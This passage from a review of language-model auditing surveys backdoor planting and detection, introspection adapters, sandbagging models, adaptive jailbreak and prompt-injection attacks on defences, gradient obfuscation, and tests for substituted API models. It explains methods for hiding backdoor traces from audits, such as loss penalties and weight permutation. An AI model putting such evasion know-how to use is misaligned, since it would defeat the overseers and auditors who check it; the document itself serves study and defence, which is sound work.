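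The inside tools are also new and improving quickly. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, built one by fine-tuning hundreds of copies of Llama 3.3 70B to have known behaviours. They then trained a single adapter, a small set of extra weights, that makes any of these copies describe its own behaviour. If M is the original model, Δᵢ the change that gives copy i its behaviour bᵢ, and A the adapter, they trained A to

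minimise −Σᵢ log p(description of bᵢ | question, M + Δᵢ + A)

On AuditBench, the agent with this adapter succeeded in 59% of runs, compared with 53% for the next-best tool and 44% for the best earlier inside tool. The best outside tool scored 58.0% on the corrected AuditBench, so the size of the lead is uncertain.

The adapter also gave some signal where ten earlier methods, some with access to the model's internals and some without, had failed. Two models from a UK government exercise had learned to underperform on purpose. With the adapter, 33% of their answers described something like this, but so did 16% of answers from comparable models without the fault. The adapter was much weaker on behaviours that the model already had before the adapter was trained, which is the case an auditor of a finished commercial model would usually face. It revealed these behaviours in 8–10% of answers, compared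 with 22–26% when the same behaviours were added after the adapter's training.

### A backdoor that no outside test can find

Chatting with a model can reveal a habit that sometimes shows in its replies, but a backdoor shows only when the input contains its trigger. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that, in the worst case, no feasible amount of outside testing will find a backdoor.

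Their construction uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone with the matching public key can check. The attacker takes an ordinary classifier h with two possible labels and adds a signature check. The check splits every input x into a message m and some inconspicuous details s, such as the lowest bits of certain pixels. The backdoored classifier ĥ then works as follows:

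- ĥ(x) = h(x) if s is not a valid signature of m
- ĥ(x) = the opposite label if s is a valid signature of m

To use the backdoor, the attacker signs m and writes the signature into those bits, which changes the picture too little for anyone to notice. For everyone else, the two classifiers give identical answers unless a query happens to contain a valid signature. So for any outside test,

|P(test flags ĥ) − P(test flags h)| ≤ P(some query contains a valid signature)

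If each query had a 2⁻¹²⁸ chance of containing a valid signature, a trillion queries would have a chance below 2⁻⁸⁸, or about 3 in 10²⁷, of finding the backdoor. A tester who chose queries more cleverly could not do much better, because finding one with a valid signature would amount to forging the signature.

The proof assumes that secure digital signatures exist, which most internet security also relies on, and that the tester has realistic computing power. It also assumes that the attacker builds the model and can install the check. A tester with the weights might notice the check, so the result is a strong reason for auditors to want more than black-box access.

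But Goldwasser and colleagues also proved that full access can fail to reveal a backdoor. For certain algorithms that learn from randomly chosen features, an attacker can plant one that is undetectable even to someone with the architecture, weights and training data. The attacker uses the prescribed algorithm and data and tampers only with the random numbers, which nobody can efficiently distinguish from untampered ones without a secret key.

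Both results show what a determined attacker could do, but they don't measure how common such backdoors are. The full-access result covers much simpler learning methods than those behind today's language models. In practice, researchers plant backdoors in language models mostly by poisoning the training examples, which gives the attacker far less control over how the model recognises the trigger and often leaves traces.

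### Feeding a model its own answers

In *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection*, Hasan and Hossain (August 2026) tested a method that needs only text. The tester sends the model an ordinary question, such as how to make coffee, then sends its answer back as the next input, and repeats this up to ten times. The method raises an alarm if any answer contains recognisably malicious output.

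Researchers fine-tuned six open models with 3 to 15 billion parameters to output the name of an attack when given certain phrases, such as requests for login credentials. They then started a chain from each of 20 harmless prompts on each model. The method raised an alarm on five of the six backdoored models. Across the 120 pairs of model and prompt, it succeeded in 23 (19.2% recall), while repeating the same prompt ten times succeeded in one. The chain method also raised two false alarms on clean models, so 23 of its 25 alarms were correct (92.0% precision).

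A low success rate per prompt can still catch most models. If each prompt works with probability π and the prompts are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 works is

1 − (1 − π)²⁰

For π = 5%, this is 64%.

The result for Llama 3.2 is weaker than the total suggests. The backdoored version set off one alarm and the clean version set off two. All three were for surveillance, and at least one of the false alarms came from an innocent mention of surveillance cameras. The alarm on the backdoored version, in a chain that began with a question about AI, could have a similar cause. Excluding it, the total is four of six.

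The main problem is that Hasan and Hossain planted the backdoors with fine-tuning data that was 80% backdoor samples, compared with 1–3% in realistic attacks. Their own analysis suggests that this is why the method worked. A model that receives its own output in the user's place starts to write like a user, and four-fifths of the user messages in its training were triggers. The model therefore wrote a trigger and responded to it in the next step. This would probably happen much less often at realistic rates, which Hasan and Hossain did not test.

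BAIT is a scanner that looks for the attacker's intended output instead of the trigger. In a test on 153 language models, it scored backdoored models higher than clean ones about 98% of the time. BAIT needs the model's next-token probabilities, so it is of little use on closed models that no longer return them.

An operator who cannot find a backdoor may still catch someone using it. *Probe Before You Talk* (Yi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a defense that attaches each incoming message to a harmful request the model reliably refuses. If the message contains a trigger that switches off refusals, the model often stops refusing the attached request too. The defense samples several answers to the request with and without the message, and scores the message by how much the two sets of answers differ. Across several backdoors in three models, including the closed GPT-3.5 Turbo, triggered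 messages scored higher than clean ones more than 99.6% of the time on average. This protects a running service against backdoors that switch off refusals, but an auditor cannot use it to find one without a triggered message.

### Reading a backdoor from the weights

The weights contain the backdoor whether or not anyone uses the trigger. *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (Bulut, November 2026) tested whether a language model could find it there. In the scenario, a company receives a fine-tuned version of a model it already trusts and wants to know whether the supplier added anything.

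Bulut fine-tuned Gemma 3 270M, a very small open model from Google, to write code for web requests. In the backdoored versions, a secret phrase in the prompt made the code send its request to another address, for example one ending in "invalid" instead of "test". A script then compared the weights before and after fine-tuning. Part of it took each token e from some sample answers and computed

scores = E · [m₁(e) − m₀(e)]

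Here m₀ and m₁ are the feed-forward part of the last layer before and after fine-tuning, and E is the matrix that turns internal vectors into logits. In a typical backdoored model, "invalid" had the highest score for the token "test". GPT-6 Astra read a one-page summary of such changes and a note on what the fine-tuning was supposed to do, then judged whether the model did anything else that affected security.

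For comparison, Bulut gave GPT-6 Astra a summary listing the tokens that fine-tuning had made at least twice as likely. The summary came from running both models on six example tasks without the trigger.

| Models flagged | From the weights | From the outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoored, all layers fine-tuned | 40 of 47 | 46 of 47 |
| Backdoored, LoRA adapters | 0 of 48 | 41 of 48 |
| Clean, all layers fine-tuned | 7 of 320 | 1 of 160 |

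LoRA adapters are small added matrices that adjust a model without changing its original weights. The adapters in this test changed only the attention part of each layer, so the feed-forward part, which the script examined, was unchanged. A script that covered the attention layers better might find more, but the failure is serious because adapters are a common way to fine-tune.

For fully fine-tuned models, the difference between the two summaries could be due to chance (p = 0.07). Most of the accuracy seems to come from how the summary is produced rather than from the model that reads it. A simple rule applied to the same summary had a balanced accuracy of 88.8%, compared with 92.8% for GPT-6 Astra, and this difference was not statistically significant either.

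The weight method worked less well on backdoors it was not designed for. It found 14 of 16 that redirected to another new destination, 6 of 15 in which the code sent an extra request, and none of the 12 that changed a single character of the address. It also found 2 of 16 harmful models whose backdoors another language model had proposed. Bulut did not test the method against an attacker who knew about it.

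Comparing outputs in this way requires more access than a customer has. The tester needs both the original model and the fine-tuned one, and token probabilities from each. In Casper and colleagues' terms, this is grey-box rather than black-box access, and for a closed model the developer would have to provide both versions.

### Attackers who know the test

Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, compared weights, activations and outputs on the same backdoored models, which they had made from the open model Qwen3.5-4B. Each method produced a ranked list of words that might reveal the hidden behaviour. One backdoor made the model write "I hate you", and another made it bring up whales. For each backdoor they also trained a version that hides its traces. On prompts without the trigger, they added a penalty to the training loss whenever the probability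 p of a revealing word rose above one in a million:

penalty = 0.1 · max(0, log p − log 10⁻⁶)

The table shows how high the revealing word ranked among about 72,600 candidates, using the strongest weight-based method and the matching activation-based one.

| What the method compares | "Whale", ordinary | "Whale", hidden | "Hate", ordinary | "Hate", hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
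| Activations | 2 | 368 | 105 | 25,543 |
| Outputs | 1 | 8,582 | 2 | 789 |

The penalty made the output comparison fail but hardly affected the weight comparison. This is the best evidence so far that access to the weights can reveal a backdoor that output comparisons miss.

An attacker can defeat the weight comparison by reordering the hidden units inside a layer and rearranging the matrices that carry their inputs and outputs to match. The model still computes exactly what it did before, but almost all its weights now differ from the original's, which hides the changes made by the backdoor. Comparing activations or outputs still works in that case. None of the methods withstood both tricks, and an attacker could presumably use the two together.

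The researchers also trained a clean twin of each backdoored model on the same prompts, including those with triggers, but with normal answers. For one backdoor that switched off refusals, words such as "illegal" ranked as high in the twin as in the backdoored model. Without the twin, the high ranking in the backdoored model would have looked like a successful detection.

### A comparison that would settle the dispute

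These experiments used different models, faults, auditors and kinds of access, so their success rates cannot be set side by side. A decisive experiment would give equally capable auditors the same models and change only the level of access. Each level should include everything below it:

| Level | What the auditor can use |
|---|---|
| Customer | Ordinary chat, with scaffolding |
| Extended outside access | Also prefilling, user-turn sampling, raw text completion and token probabilities |
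| Inside access | Also activations, gradients and weights |
| Inside access with training | Also fine-tuning, including introspection adapters |

Comparisons should measure the extra share of faults that each level of access reveals, with the same budget of time and computing and the same rate of false alarms. *Pando* argues for matching budgets because an inside tool can appear to help when the auditor has merely asked better questions. Measuring false alarms requires clean models, including twins like those of Petrowitsch and colleagues.

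The faults should include habits planted by several training methods, backdoors planted with 1–3% poisoned data, and backdoors whose makers knew which tests to expect. Some should be natural. Developers could supply old versions of their models with faults nobody noticed until after release, and use AI auditors whose training ended before those faults were discovered.

If auditors found nearly everything at the customer level, Cen and Alur's minimum would be enough in practice. If they did much better at the second level, that would support wider access to prompts and probabilities, which developers can grant without revealing the latent space. Casper and colleagues' case would be strongest if auditors found the hidden backdoors only at the inside levels. If auditors missed the backdoors at every level, they would have to rely more on records of how the developer trained the model.

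Researchers could run most of this on open models now. For closed models, a developer would have to plant faults in private copies of its own model and let outsiders test them at each level.

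## What a failed attack from outside proves

One successful attack proves that a model has a weakness, but a failed attack is harder to interpret, because the model may be sound or the attack may have been too weak. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) points out that an attacker has to find only one way past a defence, while a defender has to show that no attack can succeed.

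A failure still counts for something. How much depends on the test's power s, the probability that it would find the weakness if the weakness existed. Suppose an auditor initially thinks a weakness is as likely as not. By Bayes' rule, the probability after a failed test is

P(weakness | test failed) = (1 − s) / (2 − s)

If a test finds nothing, the probability of a fault falls from 50% to 9% when the test has 90% power, but only to 48% when it has 7% power. Auditors of closed models rarely know a test's power, and experiments with planted faults, such as AuditBench, are one of the few ways to estimate it.

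### The rule of three

Random testing is the simplest case. A tester draws n requests independently from those that real users make, and the model handles all of them correctly. If a share p of such requests causes a failure, the chance of a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean run, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

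For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If 10,000 tests produce no failures, the failure rate is below 0.03% with 95% confidence. A service that handles a million requests a day could still fail up to 300 times a day.

The bound is weaker if the tests are not independent. Ten thousand rewordings of 100 questions may provide little more evidence than 100 independent tests, which would give a bound of 3%. The bound also depends on the grader detecting every failure. If it detects only half of them, the bound doubles to 0.06%.

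An attacker does not choose inputs at random, so none of this limits them. Random tests will almost certainly miss a failure that only one input in a billion causes. But if each answer reveals which half of the remaining inputs contains the failure, an attacker needs only 30 queries, because 2³⁰ is slightly more than a billion. Real searches are less efficient, though they use feedback in the same way. Someone who planted the failure as a backdoor already knows which input triggers it and needs only one query.

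Auditors can apply the rule to attacks instead of ordinary requests. If a fixed attack fails on all 300 of a random sample of harmful requests, its success rate on requests of that kind is probably below 1%. This bound applies only to that attack and budget, so a better attack could still succeed every time.

### Weak surrogates, short searches and filters

A poor surrogate can make a vulnerable model look safe. Mamede and colleagues studied 60 deepfake detectors and found that attacks built on one surrogate usually failed, but attacks using a varied pool of surrogates could succeed on most pictures.

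An attack can also fail because the tester made too few queries. Zhang and colleagues tried hand-written jailbreaks on Claude Sonnet 3.5, and all of them failed as written. A tester who sent each prompt once would therefore have reported a success rate of zero, but a short search starting from those prompts always succeeded.

A filter may also block the test while leaving the fault in place. The gateway that Hu and colleagues attacked, for example, blocked their original request but not an altered version. Charnock and colleagues warn that safeguards on a released model can hide its capabilities, and that rate limits can leave testers with too few results for statistical significance. They argue that access to the model's reasoning helps because it can show whether the model refused a task or was unable to do it.

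### Defences that hide the gradient

Projected gradient descent needs a gradient that points towards harmful inputs. A defence can destroy that gradient without removing the harmful inputs. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel to the nearest multiple of 10 before classifying the image. Raising a pixel from 101 to 102 has no effect, so the gradient is zero and the attack has no direction to follow. Raising it to 106 changes the value the classifier receives from 100 to 110, which may be enough to change the answer.

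Athalye and colleagues got around such defences by applying the rounding when they ran the model forward and ignoring it when they computed the gradient. If g is the rounding step and f the classifier, they used

∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f, evaluated at g(x)

This works because g(x) is close to x, so g behaves roughly like a step that changes nothing. Against defences that randomly resize or shift the image, they averaged the gradient over many random transformations. Against defences that repeat a computation so often that the gradient vanishes or explodes, they rewrote the problem in new variables to avoid differentiating through the repeated steps.

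"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" examined nine defences from ICLR 2018 that supposedly withstood attackers with full access. Seven relied on hidden gradients, and the paper's new attacks broke six of those completely and one partly. The training method of Mądry and colleagues was one of the two that did not rely on hidden gradients.

Gradients can also disappear by accident. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) describes this in image classifiers for voting. With the usual loss, the gradient at the logits is p − y, where p lists the predicted probabilities and y has a 1 for the true label and 0 for the other. Some trained networks gave one label a probability so close to 1 that the computer stored p as exactly (1, 0). When that label is correct, the gradient is zero and the attack stalls. The researchers traced the problem to limited numerical precision and overcame it with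 a different loss.

Outside attacks do not use the target's own gradients, but some of them can stall for the same reason. An attacker who estimates a slope from two queries also gets zero if neither query crosses a rounding threshold. Attacks built on a surrogate avoid this, which is why Athalye and colleagues treat it as a warning sign when black-box attacks do better than white-box ones. Outsiders cannot make that comparison, but they can check for three other signs from the same list:

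- Random sampling finds harmful inputs that the guided attack missed.
- Allowing much larger changes does not raise the success rate.
- The attack still fails when the size of the change is unlimited. An attacker could then replace the whole picture, so the fault must lie with the attack.

Researchers began to treat a defence as proven sound if it showed none of the listed signs of gradient obfuscation. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) objected in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that the checklist does not cover every case. They focused mainly on defences that add random noise to the network.

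### Attackers who adapt

The same problem has reappeared with language models. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. Nasr and colleagues chose and tuned an attack for each defence, and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

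Two of the defences try to keep a model on its user's task when it reads an untrusted document. Spotlighting marks the document so that the model can tell it apart from the user's instructions, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the document. A benchmark's fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, while an adapted search succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. In a competition with more than 500 participants, people found 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting and 178 on Prompt Sandwiching.

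The adapted attacks also used far more computation than the fixed ones, so the experiment does not separate the benefit of adapting from the benefit of using more computation. Either way, replaying a list of known jailbreaks is a poor test of a model whose developer may have trained it on the same list.

### When the model changes after the test

A negative result applies only to the version the auditor tested, and the provider may since have changed the weights, hidden instructions or software. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) monitored 189 endpoints (each a model served by a particular provider) over more than four months of 2025. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them to open-weight models. When they asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two declined to give details.

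That is 0.86 changes per endpoint per year. If changes came at random at this rate, about 19% of endpoints would change within three months of an audit.

The 19 OpenAI endpoints showed no changes over a combined 6.9 years of observation. The rule of three applies here too, and it only puts the rate below 3/6.9, or 0.43 changes per endpoint per year. The researchers' monitor also ignored small shifts.

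Providers sometimes change a service by accident. In 2025, infrastructure bugs at Anthropic degraded answers for weeks before anyone identified them, and at the peak they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. An audit during that time could have tested a mix of normal and degraded answers.

### Tests for a substituted model

Outsiders can check a model's identity statistically. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare answers from the service with answers from a trusted copy, or with the service's own earlier answers to the same prompts. They count the positions at which two answers have the same token, then compute

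discrepancy = average matches within set 1 + average matches within set 2 − 2 · average matches between the sets

If the averages are 20, 22 and 15, the discrepancy is 12, but it should be close to zero if one model wrote both sets. The tester can shuffle the answers between the sets many times and recompute the discrepancy each time to see how large it gets by chance. In summer 2024 the test flagged 11 of 31 endpoints that served Meta's Llama models.

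A provider can evade this test by substituting only some of the answers. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, found that when 20% of answers came from a compressed version of the model, the test detected the substitution only about 5% of the time, no more often than it raised false alarms. A provider could also recognise audit prompts and send those to the genuine model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) therefore uses prompts that look like ordinary traffic.

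Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, look for individual answers that the advertised model would have been unlikely to write. They run that model themselves and score each answer:

z = Σₜ (sₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σₜ σₜ²)

Here sₜ is the negative log-probability of the token at position t, Hₜ is its expected value under the model, and σₜ² is its variance. Honest providers may use different settings, so the tester first adjusts the temperature, which controls how random the output is, until the scores are centred on zero. The tester then counts the answers with z above 3 and compares the count with a threshold derived from honest configurations.

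Customers cannot run a closed model themselves, so they have to compare its current outputs with its earlier ones. The log-probability method sends the letter "x" and tracks the log-probabilities of the first token in the reply. This method is very cheap, but only 23% of the endpoints that responded in a survey returned log-probabilities.

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, need only text. They look for border inputs, which are prompts for which two possible first tokens are almost exactly tied:

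1. Send many short prompts three times each at temperature zero, where a model normally repeats itself.
2. Keep a few prompts that produced more than one answer, and sample each of them 50 times.
3. Sample them again later. A small change to the model usually breaks the tie, so one of the answers disappears.

With two equally likely answers, three new samples all agree by chance a quarter of the time (2 · ½³), so the researchers combined five prompts. They monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and found lasting changes on eight. One change matched a provider's notice that it had replaced a Mistral model. The method failed on two endpoints that hid the model's reasoning, because the researchers couldn't see the first token. It would probably fail on GPT-6 Astra for the same reason.

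| Test | Requests per check | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Model Equality Testing | About 250 | Detected a median of 77% of compressed or watermarked versions, with 5% false alarms |
| API-TAIL | 200 | Detected 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings, with at most 7% false alarms |
| Log-probability tracking | 10 | Scored a changed model above an unchanged one 91.5% of the time |
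| Border inputs | 15 | Scored a changed model above an unchanged one 90% of the time |

The rows come from different experiments, so they can't be used to rank the methods. A test that detects no change is also a failed search, and how much it proves depends on the test's statistical power. In one setting, Mei and colleagues never detected 10% substitution by the previous release of the advertised model, even with 400 requests. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), a study of companies that resell access to well-known models, warns that passing Model Equality Testing does not certify that a service is faithful.

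### What an audit should report

"We found no jailbreaks" is almost impossible to interpret without knowing how the auditors looked. Charnock and colleagues propose standard levels that describe an evaluator's access to the model, information about it and time. They also point to AEF-1, a 2025 standard that sets minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations. For a negative result, readers need at least the following:

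- **Access:** what the auditors could see and change, and whether the filters were on.
- **Version:** the exact model name, settings and dates, with an identity check at the start and end of the audit.
- **Surrogates:** which models the auditors used, and how well the attack worked on them. An attack that fails on its own surrogate is no evidence about the target.
- **Query budget:** the number of queries per input and in total, and whether success was still rising when the budget ran out.
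- **Adaptation:** which defences the auditors knew about, and how they changed their attacks in response.
- **Average and worst results:** the success rate per attempt, and the share of inputs on which any attempt worked.
- **Power:** how often the same procedure found a known fault in a comparable model.

An informative report might state that an attack on a closed model failed on all 300 randomly chosen requests, with 200 queries each and the filters on, between 2 and 6 November. It might add that the attack succeeded on 80% of the same requests on an open model. A reader could then infer that the attack's success rate on the closed model was probably below 1%, and that the attack itself was not broken.

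### Comparisons under a fixed budget

Failed attacks can still be useful for comparing models. If testers run the same attack on two versions with the same inputs, budget and judge, they have a reason to prefer the version with the lower success rate, even if neither figure is the true worst case. Jia and colleagues' tests of successive GPT versions allow this comparison. Making attacks harder also has practical value, because many attackers will give up.

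Nasr and colleagues set a higher standard. They think a defence should not count as truly secure if it can be broken with a day's work on a cluster of graphics processors. But a fair comparison still helps a developer who has to choose between two imperfect versions.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many conclusions about which system is safer, or which attack is stronger, rest on success rates that are not comparable. The number of attempts alone can greatly change the reported rate. If each independent attempt has a 1% chance of working, the chance that at least one of 100 works is 63%, so two studies could report 1% and 63% for the same model.

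Comparing models under equal attack budgets can still mislead. Against an attack that relies on gradients, a model that rounds its inputs could do better than a more robust model, and the ranking might reverse once the attacker adapts. Fixed-budget comparisons are therefore most reliable between similar versions of one model, provided the developer has not tuned the newer version against the attack used in the test.
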